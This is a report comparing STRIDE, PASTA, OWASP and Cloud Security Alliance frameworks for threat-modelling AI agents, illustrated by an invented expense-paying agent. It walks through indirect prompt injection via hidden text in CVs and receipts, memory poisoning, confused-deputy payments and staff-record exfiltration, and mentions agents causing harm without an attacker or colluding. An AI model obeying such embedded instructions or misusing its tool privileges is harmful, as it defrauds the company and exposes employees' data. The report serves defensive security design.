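# Cloud Security Alliance frameworks for AI risk compared with STRIDE, OWASP and PASTA

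## What threat modelling is and what changes when software can choose its own actions

Threat modelling means working out how a system can fail, before an attack or accident happens, and deciding what to do about it. The resulting document, called a threat model, describes the system, what can go wrong with it and how its owners will respond. At Microsoft the practice dates from about 1999, when Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote an internal paper called "The threats to our products".

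Teams that build AI systems can now choose from several methods. STRIDE is a set of six threat categories from Microsoft. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, is a seven-stage procedure that starts from business objectives. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes lists of risks and a threat guide for AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes MAESTRO, a method for examining an agent's architecture layer by layer, and the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue of what safeguards must achieve. The differences matter most for tool-using agents, which are software in which a language model decides which steps to take and carries them out by calling other programs.

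### Four questions

Most current threat modelling follows four questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft, developed their wording between 2006 and 2014. He explains his reasons for each phrase in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024).

To answer "What are we working on?", a team draws a picture of the system, usually a data-flow diagram showing outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Such diagrams are older than threat modelling; O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* traces them to the structured analysis techniques of the 1970s. Shostack also accepts other drawings, such as state machines or whiteboard sketches. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that tries to analyse everything it has ever built ends up reopening old decisions, and changing finished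 software is expensive.

Analysts usually add trust boundaries to the diagram, which are lines where data or requests pass between parties with different privileges or trustworthiness. A form sent from a web browser to a bank's server crosses a trust boundary, because the user can put anything in the form and the server can move money. Analysts look at these crossings first.

Shostack deliberately leaves the word "threat" out of the next question, "What can go wrong?", because executives and engineers tend to mean different things by it. He would rather have them list problems than argue over terms. Categories such as STRIDE can help people answer the question, but Shostack, who has written a book on STRIDE, holds that people who have never heard of it can and should do threat modelling.

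The team then has to decide how to handle each problem. Shostack names four options: mitigate the risk with a new safeguard, eliminate it by changing or dropping the feature, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. In one of his examples, a signup process collects pictures of identity documents. The company never uses the pictures again but has to protect them, so the sensible response is to stop collecting them. Shostack counts the decision as part of threat modelling and the repair as ordinary development work, because teams that combine the two come to see threat modelling as slow and heavy.

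"Did we do a good job?" originally meant checking whether the team had a diagram, found some threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. It now also covers whether the people involved would do the exercise again. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, changed the wording to "good enough" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, mainly to encourage organisations that were just starting. Shostack accepts the change but thinks it draws attention away from long-term improvement. Neither wording sets a standard of proof, so a team can be pleased with its work and still have missed much of what matters.

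The manifesto's signatories also describe it as "methodology-agnostic", and a team can use any method to answer the four questions. The questions apply to an AI agent without changes, but answering them is difficult.

### How a tool-using agent works

Ordinary business software follows a sequence that a developer wrote in advance. In an agent, a language model picks the next step each time. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the foundation's threat guide for agents, attributes three core capabilities to such systems: planning, memory and the use of tools. A single run goes roughly like this:

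1. Input arrives, such as an email with a receipt attached. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the text of the email, notes from earlier runs and a description of each available tool.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's computers.
3. The model returns text. This may be a final answer, or a plan whose next step is a request to use a certain tool with certain inputs. The model executes nothing itself.
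4. The program passes the request to the tool, together with whatever credentials the tool demands.
5. The tool returns a result. The program adds it to the prompt and calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it.
6. The program stores some of what happened as agent memory, which it can read back in later steps or sessions.

Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for custom connectors to each data source. In Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision of the specification, the host is the application that contains the model, the client is the connector inside the host, and the server is the program that offers tools or data. The client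 requests a list of tools from a server, the model selects a tool, the client sends the call, and the result goes back to the model.

Two details of the current Model Context Protocol specification matter for threat modelling. First, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It advises that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not enforce this, and developers may build whatever approval step they like. Second, the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol in the July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier, which the model includes in the next call. The maintainers prefer this because the model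 can see the identifier and carry it from tool to tool. Information used to track state, once hidden in the connection, is therefore now in the prompt with everything else, so the maintainers tell authenticated servers to check the caller's permission on every call.

### What strains the older methods

A language model receives instructions and data through a single channel. This weakness is usually compared to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark the data so that the database never executes it. Language models have no equivalent. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one) from the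 text so far, and that nothing in this process separates a command from a document.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker needs no access to the system. Developers can train models to prioritise the developers' instructions, mark outside text as data, or try to detect attacks. David C expects such measures to make successful attacks less likely, but doubts that any will prevent them completely. He bases this on how models work and cites no experiment in the post, but his argument gives analysts good reason to plan for these defences failing.

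An analyst who sees a file cross a trust boundary normally asks whether the receiving program validates it. With an agent, the program can check that a receipt is a well-formed PDF with a date and a total, but it has no reliable way to check that the text contains nothing the model will follow as an instruction. Every data flow that reaches the prompt is therefore a possible source of commands.

The agent also chooses its path through the system only at run time. A data-flow diagram can still show every tool and data store the agent can reach, but not the order in which it will use them or how it will combine them. OWASP warns that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways, for instance by fetching sensitive data through one tool and placing it in a reply that a user can see. Each of those flows is legitimate on its own. The diagram can also go out of date, because an MCP server may change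 its list of tools after the review.

How much this matters depends on the system's design. OWASP describes a range from hard-coded workflows, through workflows constrained by code, to agents whose decisions depend wholly on conversation and the model's reasoning. A system near the hard-coded end is close to ordinary software, so the older methods should work nearly as well as before. Towards the other end, a system may cause harm without an attacker. OWASP's threat list includes agents that pursue a goal by harmful means with no malicious input, and this threat doesn't fit easily into methods that start from an imagined attacker.

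Finally, the agent signs in to databases and payment systems with its own accounts and keys, often when no person is watching. It can therefore become what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", because the check would rely on the model telling one party's words from another's. He therefore says the worst case of a prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

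He also cites a simple design rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is attractive but can be restrictive. An agent that pays expense claims would lose its access to payments as soon as it opened a claim. Its designer would have to separate reading claims from paying them, or put a check outside the model between the two steps.

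### The frameworks and the people behind them

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its Top 10 list of risks in web applications. Volunteers, many of them employees of technology and security companies, write its guides. Companies also sponsor its generative AI project, and OWASP states that sponsors get no special say in how the project is run. The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit that began with guidance on cloud security and later extended its work to AI.

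The Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP have a contributor in common. Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO on the Alliance's website in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), which lists him as a fellow of the Alliance and a co-chair of its AI safety working groups. OWASP also credits him as a core contributor to its agentic threat guide, which recommends MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE. That recommendation has some value, but it is not independent.

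Huang argues that a new method is needed because STRIDE and PASTA give no specific guidance on attacks against machine-learning models, such as poisoned training data, and cope badly with agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. He designed the alternative, MAESTRO, so his argument should be treated with some caution. OWASP's contributors partly agree with him, writing that STRIDE and PASTA are "rooted in traditional cyber vulnerabilities" and need extending or mapping to AI. But they chose not to build their own guide on MAESTRO, explaining that a formal methodology can put newcomers off and that MAESTRO also covers conventional software and machine-learning threats outside their subject.

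These frameworks are different kinds of things, so they compete less than they appear to. The table sorts them by type and by the main question each one helps to answer.

| Framework | Kind | What a team gets from it | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Threat categories | Six headings under which to look for threats | What can go wrong? |
| PASTA | Process | Seven stages from business objectives to ranked risks | What are we working on, and what can go wrong? Its ranking also informs what to do |
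| OWASP's lists and agentic threat guide | Risk lists | Named risks with examples and suggested mitigations | What can go wrong? |
| MAESTRO | Layered method | An architecture in layers, with typical threats for each | What are we working on, and what can go wrong? |
| AICM | Control catalogue | Control objectives that an auditor can check | What are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? |

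A team could run PASTA as its overall process, use STRIDE and an OWASP list to find threats within it, and turn to AICM for safeguards, without contradiction. Huang himself presents MAESTRO as building on STRIDE and PASTA. The frameworks compete only in finding threats. STRIDE, the OWASP lists and MAESTRO all help people think of what can go wrong, and a team with one free afternoon will probably use just one of them.

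### The expense agent

To compare the methods on equal terms, this report uses one invented example, an expense agent that handles staff claims for a company. An employee emails a claim with receipts attached. The agent reads it, calls a model hosted by an outside provider, consults the company's expense policy and its own memory of earlier claims, and looks up the employee through a human-resources (HR) tool. It then replies to the employee and, if the claim is in order, pays it through a payment tool. The agent reaches both tools over MCP. A person must approve any payment above 500 euros.

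This design has only one agent, which neither writes nor runs code. OWASP's guide has a similar example, an automated expense reimbursement workflow, but it uses several agents and so also faces threats from one agent misleading another.

A data-flow diagram of the expense agent has nine parts. The outside parties are the claimant, the approver and the model provider. The processes are the agent, the HR tool and the payment tool. The stores are the policy store, the memory and the log. Thirteen flows connect them, and all of them begin or end at the agent:

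| Flow | From | To | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claimant | Agent | Emailed claim with attachments |
| 2 | Agent | Claimant | Reply |
| 3 | Agent | Model provider | Prompt |
| 4 | Model provider | Agent | Model's answer or tool request |
| 5 | Policy store | Agent | Expense rules |
| 6 | Memory | Agent | Notes from earlier claims |
| 7 | Agent | Memory | New notes |
| 8 | Agent | HR tool | Query about an employee |
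| 9 | HR tool | Agent | Staff record, including bank details |
| 10 | Agent | Approver | Request to approve a payment above 500 euros |
| 11 | Approver | Agent | Decision |
| 12 | Agent | Payment tool | Payment order |
| 13 | Agent | Log | Record of each step |

The diagram leaves out simple acknowledgements, such as the payment tool's confirmation that it has received an order. Both approval flows run through the agent, so the payment tool has no direct link to the approver. Nobody can refuse the tool call for a payment of 500 euros or less. This falls short of the advice in the MCP specification, but making such payments without human approval is the reason a company would want the agent.

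Two trust boundaries are easy to draw. The first separates the company's systems from the three outside parties, and flows 1 to 4, 10 and 11 cross it. The second separates the agent from the HR and payment tools, which can reveal staff records and move money, and flows 8, 9 and 12 cross it. The remaining four flows connect the agent to its own stores and cross neither boundary. But the text that enters memory through flow 7 may come from a claimant's email, or from a receipt that a hotel wrote and the claimant forwarded, and flow 6 can bring it back weeks later while the agent is handling someone else's claim.

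## STRIDE, applied to each part of a data-flow diagram

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced STRIDE for every Microsoft product team to use while designing software. The paper was not publicly available for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*, a retrospective from Adam Shostack's consultancy, Shostack + Associates.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can have an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For the expense agent, a payment to the wrong account is a threat, a payment tool that accepts any account number is a vulnerability, and a claim crafted to insert a false account number is an attack.

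### Six categories and the properties they violate

Each category corresponds to a security property the system should have. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), an article for software developers, matched the categories to the properties. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) added short definitions for Microsoft staff new to the vocabulary. The last column below applies the categories to the invented expense agent.

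| Category | Property violated | Meaning | Example in the expense agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | An outsider files a claim in an employee's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone edits the expense rules to raise the hotel limit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action | An approver denies having approved a payment |
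| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | A reply to one employee contains another's bank details |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | Thousands of junk claims keep the agent busy |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A claimant triggers a payment that only an approver may allow |

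Knowing which property a threat violates helps the team choose a defence. Spoofing calls for better authentication, and elevation of privilege calls for a better check on who may do what.

### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft had the categories for years before it had a reliable way to use them. The engineer Larry Osterman describes the early meetings in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?*, a 2007 post. People went round the diagram asking what the spoofing threat to each component was, then the tampering threat, and so on, and the results were haphazard. They then noticed that some categories make sense only for some types of element. This became STRIDE-per-element, which Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes as a process that engineers with little security training can follow. In outline:

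1. Draw a data-flow diagram of the system.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. Take each element in turn and look for threats in the categories that fit its type.
4. Decide on a response to each threat. Shostack's order of preference is to redesign the feature, use a standard safeguard, invent a new safeguard (with caution), or accept the risk.
5. Check that the diagram matches the finished code, that the team has considered every category that applies, and that every threat has a response.

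Hernan and colleagues focus mainly on the diagram and give some rules for checking it. Every data store needs both a writer and a reader, because data has to come from somewhere and is stored for a reason. A process must sit between a person and a data store. The team can merge similar elements inside one trust boundary. It should model only one side of a boundary in detail at a time, and treat everything on the other side as an external party that could behave in any way.

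The expense agent's diagram breaks the rule about writers and readers twice, because it shows nobody writing to the policy store and nobody reading the log. Both gaps matter because whoever edits the policy decides what the agent will pay, and a log that nobody reads will not expose fraud. A careful team would add the missing people and programs before going further. The count below uses the simpler diagram, so it is a slight underestimate.

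The next table shows which categories apply to which elements.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data store | | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Osterman explains some of the blanks. An outside party may be a person, and an attacker can impersonate a person, who can also deny having done something, but tampering with a person makes little sense here. A data store holds data but has no privileges to elevate. The Microsoft authors differ only on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Hernan and colleagues leave it out, Osterman lists it for all stores, and Shostack applies it only to logs, which an attacker may erase or flood to hide what happened.

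Shostack traces the table to Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard's unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and of problems reported to Microsoft. He made "no claim of universal applicability" for it and expected other organisations to extend or replace it. A blank cell therefore means that Microsoft seldom had to fix that kind of problem in its own products in the early 2000s, which is weak evidence about software built around a language model.

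### Working by interaction

A variant called STRIDE-per-interaction examines each exchange between two elements. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) defines an interaction as an origin, a destination and whatever passes between them. In its example, a home-monitoring sensor sends data to a gateway that keeps no log, so the gateway can deny having received it. The expense agent has thirteen interactions, one for each flow. For the flow that carries the approver's refusal, for instance, the analyst would ask whether anything proves that the agent received it.

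This variant needs a larger reference table. In a 2014 book quoted by Mbaka and Tuma, Shostack calls it "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". However, experiments with students have found no significant difference between the variants in precision or productivity.

Each interaction still covers only one hop. Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that they could not show that a system was safe from spoofing by showing that each of its components was, and that threats often appear only when systems connect. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, repeats the caveat, citing a study of a test system for power-grid measurement in which STRIDE was lightweight and effective for single components but could miss threats that arise between them. An agent's job is to connect systems, so this limitation matters more than it used to.

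### The expense agent: 73 candidate threats

Applying the per-element table to the expense agent gives this count:

| Elements | Number | Categories for each | Candidate threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside parties (claimant, approver, model provider) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Processes (agent, HR tool, payment tool) | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Policy store and memory | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Log | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Data flows | 13 | 3 | 39 |
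| Total | 22 | | 73 |

Each of these 73 is a place to look, which may hold several threats or none worth recording. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, Osterman gets at least 18 candidates from a tiny diagram. He says that many or most of them are not meaningful and that the real work is going through them. The expense agent is small by Microsoft's standards, since Shostack put a typical diagram at between 10 and 150 elements.

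More than half of the candidates concern data flows. The agent accounts for six, the same as the HR tool, even though all thirteen flows begin or end at the agent. The model provider has only two because it is an outside party: someone could impersonate it, or it could deny having sent an answer. Yet the provider's model chooses every step the agent takes. Tampering on flow 4 covers an answer that someone alters in transit, but no cell covers an unaltered answer from a model that has gone wrong. The advice from Hernan and colleagues to distrust everything beyond the boundary partly fills this gap, because a team that follows it will treat each tool request from the model as untrusted input.

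Here are five of the candidates written out in full, with invented details and amounts.

| Element and category | Threat | Response | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant, spoofing | An outsider forges an employee's address and files a claim. The money goes to the account in the HR record, but the agent's reply may reveal details of earlier claims. | Verify the sender's domain. Reply only to the address in the HR record. | An intruder inside the employee's real mailbox passes both checks. |
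| Payment order (flow 12), tampering | Someone on the company network copies a valid order and sends it again, and the payment tool pays twice. | Give every claim a unique number. The payment tool refuses a number it has already paid. | An employee who files one receipt as two claims gets two numbers. |
| Approver, repudiation | An approver allows a payment of 2,000 euros and later denies it. The log holds only the agent's account of the decision. | The approver signs the claim number and amount. The payment tool checks the signature. | The approver may sign without reading. |
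| Prompt (flow 3), information disclosure | The agent copies a whole staff record into the prompt, so an employee's bank details reach the model provider. | The HR tool returns a payee reference instead of an account number. The payment tool looks up the account. | Names and receipts still reach the provider. |
| Agent, elevation of privilege | Hidden text in a hotel receipt tells the agent to pay 480 euros to an outside account. The amount is too small to need an approver. | The payment tool pays only to the account that belongs to the employee's payee reference. | Hidden text can still inflate a claim or plant a false note in memory. |

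The payee reference helps with the last two threats, but it adds a flow from the payment tool to the HR tool. The team would have to put that flow on the diagram and check it like the others.

### Where does a hidden instruction belong?

The receipt is an indirect prompt injection, and an analyst could defend filing it under any of three categories.

It looks like spoofing because the hotel's text is disguised as an instruction from the developer. Shostack defines spoofing as impersonating something or someone else, which is broad enough to include this. But Kohnfelder and Garg had false credentials and stolen logins in mind, and nobody has faked a login here. The claimant really is the employee, so stronger authentication would not help.

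Tampering also fits in part. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition includes "causing a trusted entity to modify data improperly", which describes the bad payment order quite well. But the receipt arrived exactly as the hotel wrote it, so a digital signature on the file would verify.

Elevation of privilege is the closest match. One of the 1999 examples is a server that carries out privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is a confused deputy. Kohnfelder and Garg also list running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process as a common feature. That is close too, except that the receipt contains ordinary prose and the agent never runs it as code. Classifying the threat this way also leads to a defence that works, a check on the payment that does not rely on the model.

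Kohnfelder and Garg described a problem even closer to the expense agent's, which they called privilege misuse and placed outside their six categories. It occurs when a user with administrator rights browses an untrusted website or edits a document from an untrusted source. They thought software could not fully solve this and left much of it to customers' policies, such as not browsing the internet from an administrator's account. The expense agent's job requires it to open untrusted documents all day while holding payment rights.

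Awkward cases like this predate AI. Kohnfelder and Garg filed a replayed bank transaction under spoofing, while Hernan and colleagues treated replayed sales data as tampering. The 2006 article advises readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology" and welcomes some duplication. That is sensible as long as the team finds the threat somewhere. The greater danger is that a team unaware of prompt injection could consider all 73 candidates and still miss it. For flow 1, the team would ask whether someone could alter the email, and for the agent, it might think only of stolen administrator rights. Microsoft's teams used to fill such gaps with known attack patterns and threat trees, which are prepared lists of the ways a threat can occur, but those published in 2006 could not have included prompt injection.

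### What the method takes for granted

STRIDE-per-element assumes that every part of the system has a fixed role, and uses that role to decide which threat categories apply. This assumption can fail for the memory store, which is exempt from elevation of privilege because stored data has no privileges of its own. The exemption works for a file that programs only read, but notes in agent memory go back into the prompt, where the model may follow them. An attacker who plants a note can therefore use the agent's payment rights weeks later. The exemption also relies on programs being able to tell code from data, which language models cannot do reliably.

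The method also assumes that the team knows the flows in advance. Osterman wrote that the threats to a given design are static, so a diagram always yields the same set. He added in a follow-up post that this holds only if the diagram is accurate and the design doesn't change. If the company that runs the payment tool added a function for changing bank details, the agent could discover it over MCP and start using it the same day. Flow 12 would look the same on the diagram but carry a far more dangerous kind of request.

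Finally, STRIDE relies on trust boundaries staying where the team drew them. These boundaries run between boxes in the diagram, but the expense agent mixes text from employees, hotels and the policy's writers inside one box and acts on all of it with the same privileges. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending less effort on flows that stay inside a boundary, though they warn that such flows still carry some risk. Following this advice would give low priority to the expense agent's two memory flows, even though they can carry a hotel's hidden text from one claim to another.

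### Do agents break STRIDE?

Practitioners disagree about how much of this is new. Michael Novack, who teaches threat modelling at Shostack's consultancy, writes in *Threat Modeling AI Systems* that people both overcomplicate and undercomplicate AI security. One camp he describes sees it as just traditional security for another type of application.

Huang does not share that view, but he does call STRIDE a good starting point that is fairly easy to learn. He thinks it needs new or adapted categories before it can deal with agents. His three objections concern machine learning, autonomy and interactions between agents, and they are not equally strong.

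The categories cover attacks on machine learning better than he suggests. Poisoning a model's training data is a form of tampering, and stealing a model by querying it repeatedly is information disclosure. But nothing in the method would prompt an analyst to consider either attack. The expense agent's diagram does not show the training data, which the model provider holds outside the system the team has drawn.

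Autonomy is a more serious problem. Huang's example is a corrupted trading agent that sets out to maximise losses. Kohnfelder and Garg included accidents in their definition of a threat, and counted data corrupted by faulty code as tampering. But suppose the expense agent misreads the policy and pays for a meal that the rules exclude. The claimant is genuine, nobody has altered data, the log is complete, and the agent had permission to pay. An analyst could call this a failure of integrity, since Hernan and colleagues define integrity as changing data and resources only "in appropriate ways", but few people would find the problem by starting from the word "tampering".

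A team can draw two interacting agents as two processes and examine the flows between them. But if the agents collude or exploit each other's weaknesses, the harm comes from their combined behaviour, which STRIDE has always handled poorly.

Shad Malloy, a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, sees a different problem. The firm's *Taking Maestro in Stride* opens by claiming that AI leaves STRIDE intact but invalidates the idea that systems have fixed roles. Malloy later writes that STRIDE "breaks down for agentic AI", because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but his worked example clarifies his position.

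Malloy's example is an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, it only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. Malloy applies all six STRIDE categories and finds that replacing the agent with ordinary software would not materially change the threats. He then gives it access to outside vendors, company approvals and employee data, and switches to MAESTRO. In the last version, he uses both methods and classifies the agent's ability to write to the approval database as excessive permissions under MAESTRO and as tampering under STRIDE.

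The example supports using both methods, but it does not show that STRIDE would have failed. Several of the threats Malloy lists under MAESTRO are familiar and fit STRIDE's categories: exhausted computing resources, stolen keys, employee data leaking to a vendor, and an agent with too many permissions. But no STRIDE category obviously covers an agent that misunderstands a request and books a flight for the wrong employee or in the wrong year, which supports Huang's point about autonomy.

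The argument about roles is also weaker than it seems, because a process is already subject to all six categories. Treating an agent as a store, a flow or an actor as well adds no category to its row, though it does change whom the team suspects. Malloy reports that some organisations now start by assuming their own agents are insider threats. For the expense agent, this would mean designing the payment tool as if any order might come from a dishonest employee, which is good advice whichever method the team uses.

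### Adapting STRIDE to AI

The simplest adaptation is to keep the categories and add the missing knowledge about attacks. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* uses the six standard categories to organise ways someone might attack an AI system. Shostack is taking a similar approach in the second edition of his book, due in February 2027. The contents list in Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* has a chapter on STRIDE threats and a separate one on threats to language models. This adaptation gives an analyst specific attacks to look for but does not change how STRIDE treats the diagram.

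A team can also extend the per-element table, as Shostack suggested in 2008. For each flow whose contents reach the expense agent's prompt, the team could ask what happens if the text contains an instruction. This adds five candidates, one each for flows 1, 5, 6, 9 and 11. Asking about elevation of privilege for the memory store and the policy store adds two more, for a total of 80. These seven questions would probably be more useful than most of the original 39 about data flows, and they would lead even a team without AI experience to the hidden instruction in the receipt.

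Microsoft's current guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, does not mention STRIDE. It gives three reasons for a new approach: the same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow whatever instructions they receive, and tools and memory let failures spread. It treats prompt assembly as a security boundary and says AI systems often fail in the gaps between components. A team could act on this within STRIDE by drawing the agent as several processes, with one that assembles prompts and another that sends tool requests. Each extra process would add six candidate threats, and each extra data flow would add three.

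The guidance overstates the contrast with older practice when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they could not prove a system secure, and Shostack's options included accepting a risk. A fairer contrast is that these earlier writers expected strong, well-understood defences for most threats, while Microsoft now tells teams to assume that the model will sometimes misunderstand and to limit the damage when it does. Microsoft's shorter version for practitioners, *Complete AI threat modeling*, recommends giving agents the narrowest possible access to tools and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions. It refers practitioners to OWASP's agentic threat guide for details.

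The larger change is that Microsoft now tells teams to start with assets, the things they need to protect, and to decide early which actions the system must never take. Its list of assets includes data, users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. STRIDE-per-element starts from the diagram and has no such step. Teams using it give a flow that carries a polite reply the same attention as one that carries a payment order, until someone who knows the business says which matters more.

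## PASTA, from business losses to simulated attacks

A team using PASTA first works with someone who knows the business to agree on what the system is for and which losses would do the most damage. The team then looks for threats and, at the end, ranks them by those losses.

Tony UcedaVélez, head of the security consultancy VerSprite, created PASTA with Marco Morana. Their 696-page book, *Risk Centric Threat Modeling* (UcedaVélez and Morana, 2015), gives the full account. Some descriptions, such as the University of Wisconsin–Madison's course chapter *PASTA Threat Modeling*, date the method to the book. But UcedaVélez had already presented all seven stages in an OWASP conference talk, *Real World Threat Modeling Using the PASTA Methodology* (UcedaVélez, 2012).

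UcedaVélez and Morana thought that older methods stopped too early, because a threat that is possible in theory may not matter much in practice. In *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies*, UcedaVélez lists five conditions for a threat to matter. The system must support something the organisation values, and someone must have the intent or opportunity to attack it. There must also be a usable weakness, a path from that weakness to the attacker's objective, and meaningful harm as a result. A STRIDE entry such as "information disclosure" establishes none of these conditions. In the chapter published online as O'Reilly's *Intro to PASTA*, UcedaVélez and Morana call for safeguards in proportion to the value of what is being protected.

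### The seven stages

The table combines UcedaVélez's descriptions of the stages with the account of their inputs in VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*.

| Stage | Input | What the team does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define objectives | Business plans, legal duties, earlier risk assessments | Agrees what the system must achieve and which losses matter | A profile of the application, with security requirements |
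| 2. Define the technical scope | Design documents, asset inventories | Lists components, services and outside dependencies | A boundary for the analysis |
| 3. Decompose the application | Architecture documents, use cases | Maps actors, data flows, trust boundaries and existing safeguards | A data-flow diagram |
| 4. Analyse threats | Threat intelligence, logs, incident reports | Works out who would plausibly attack, and how | A list of credible threats |
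| 5. Analyse weaknesses | Test results, catalogues of known flaws | Matches flaws to the threats that could use them | Weaknesses linked to threats |
| 6. Model attacks | The diagram, threats and weaknesses | Builds attack trees and tests the paths | Attack paths, with evidence that they work |
| 7. Analyse risk and impact | Attack paths, estimates of loss | Estimates likelihood and impact, and chooses safeguards | Ranked risks and the risk that remains |

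In 2012, UcedaVélez used the example of an online bank with three million registered customers. The bank's profile covers user roles, types of data and high-risk transactions, and a second document pairs each business objective with a security requirement. For instance, to comply with American rules on identity theft and authentication, the bank needs a written programme for detecting warning signs and a risk assessment of its money transfers.

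The middle stages shorten the list of threats. For stage 4, many teams use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' observed behaviour from the research organisation MITRE. VerSprite cites a survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security company McAfee in which more than 80% of enterprises used ATT&CK, and 54% of those users applied it to threat modelling. VerSprite acknowledges that the survey did not cover PASTA. For stage 5, VerSprite warns against ranking vulnerabilities by published severity alone, because attackers are known to have exploited fewer than 5% of those publicly catalogued.

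For the expense agent, the stages might go like this, with invented details. In stage 1, the company says it wants to pay routine claims without a person reading them, and a leak of staff records would be its worst outcome. In stage 2, the team includes the outside model in the scope as a dependency that nobody at the company can inspect. In stage 3, the team reuses the nine-part diagram. In stage 4, it finds from old emails that about 20 claims a year contain hidden instructions, some from dishonest employees and some from outsiders who forge an employee's address. In stage 5, it finds three weaknesses: the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, the payment tool accepts any account number, and the HR tool returns any employee's record.

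### Attack trees

An attack tree is a diagram with an attacker's goal at the root. Below the goal are the ways of reaching it, and below those are the steps each one requires. Some branches are alternatives, and the attacker needs only one of them, while others are steps that must all succeed. UcedaVélez credits the foundational description of attack trees to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier.

Distinguishing alternatives from required steps helps a team decide where to place safeguards. Blocking one required step defeats the whole branch, but if one alternative is blocked, an attacker can try another.

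In the bank's tree, a fraudster infects a customer's computer through either a phishing email or a malicious advertisement. The malware steals the login details, and the fraudster logs in through the customer's own machine and sends the money to an accomplice, who passes it on. UcedaVélez combines such trees with abuse cases, in which someone deliberately misuses a function that works as designed. For example, the bank asks a security question before a transfer, and the malware adds a fake question to the page to capture the answer. A hidden instruction in a receipt is an abuse case of the expense agent's main function, reading receipts.

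The expense agent's tree has two branches, and every step in a branch must succeed:

- **Goal: profit from a claim with a hidden instruction**
  - **Path A: obtain a payment**
    - The agent obeys the hidden instruction.
    - It orders a payment of 450 euros to the attacker's account, below the limit for human approval.
  - **Path B: obtain staff records**
    - The agent obeys the hidden instruction.
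    - It fetches other employees' records from the HR tool and puts them in its reply.

The team calculates how likely a path is by multiplying together the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

### What the expense agent could lose in a year

Stage 7 turns the tree into money. All the figures here are invented.

| | Path A: payment | Path B: staff records |
|---|---|---|
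| Claims with hidden instructions | 20 a year | 20 a year |
| Claims in which the agent obeys (10%) | 2 a year | 2 a year |
| Share of those that reach the goal | 50% | 20% |
| Successful attacks | 1 a year | 0.4 a year |
| Loss from each | 450 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Expected loss | 450 euros a year | 40,000 euros a year |

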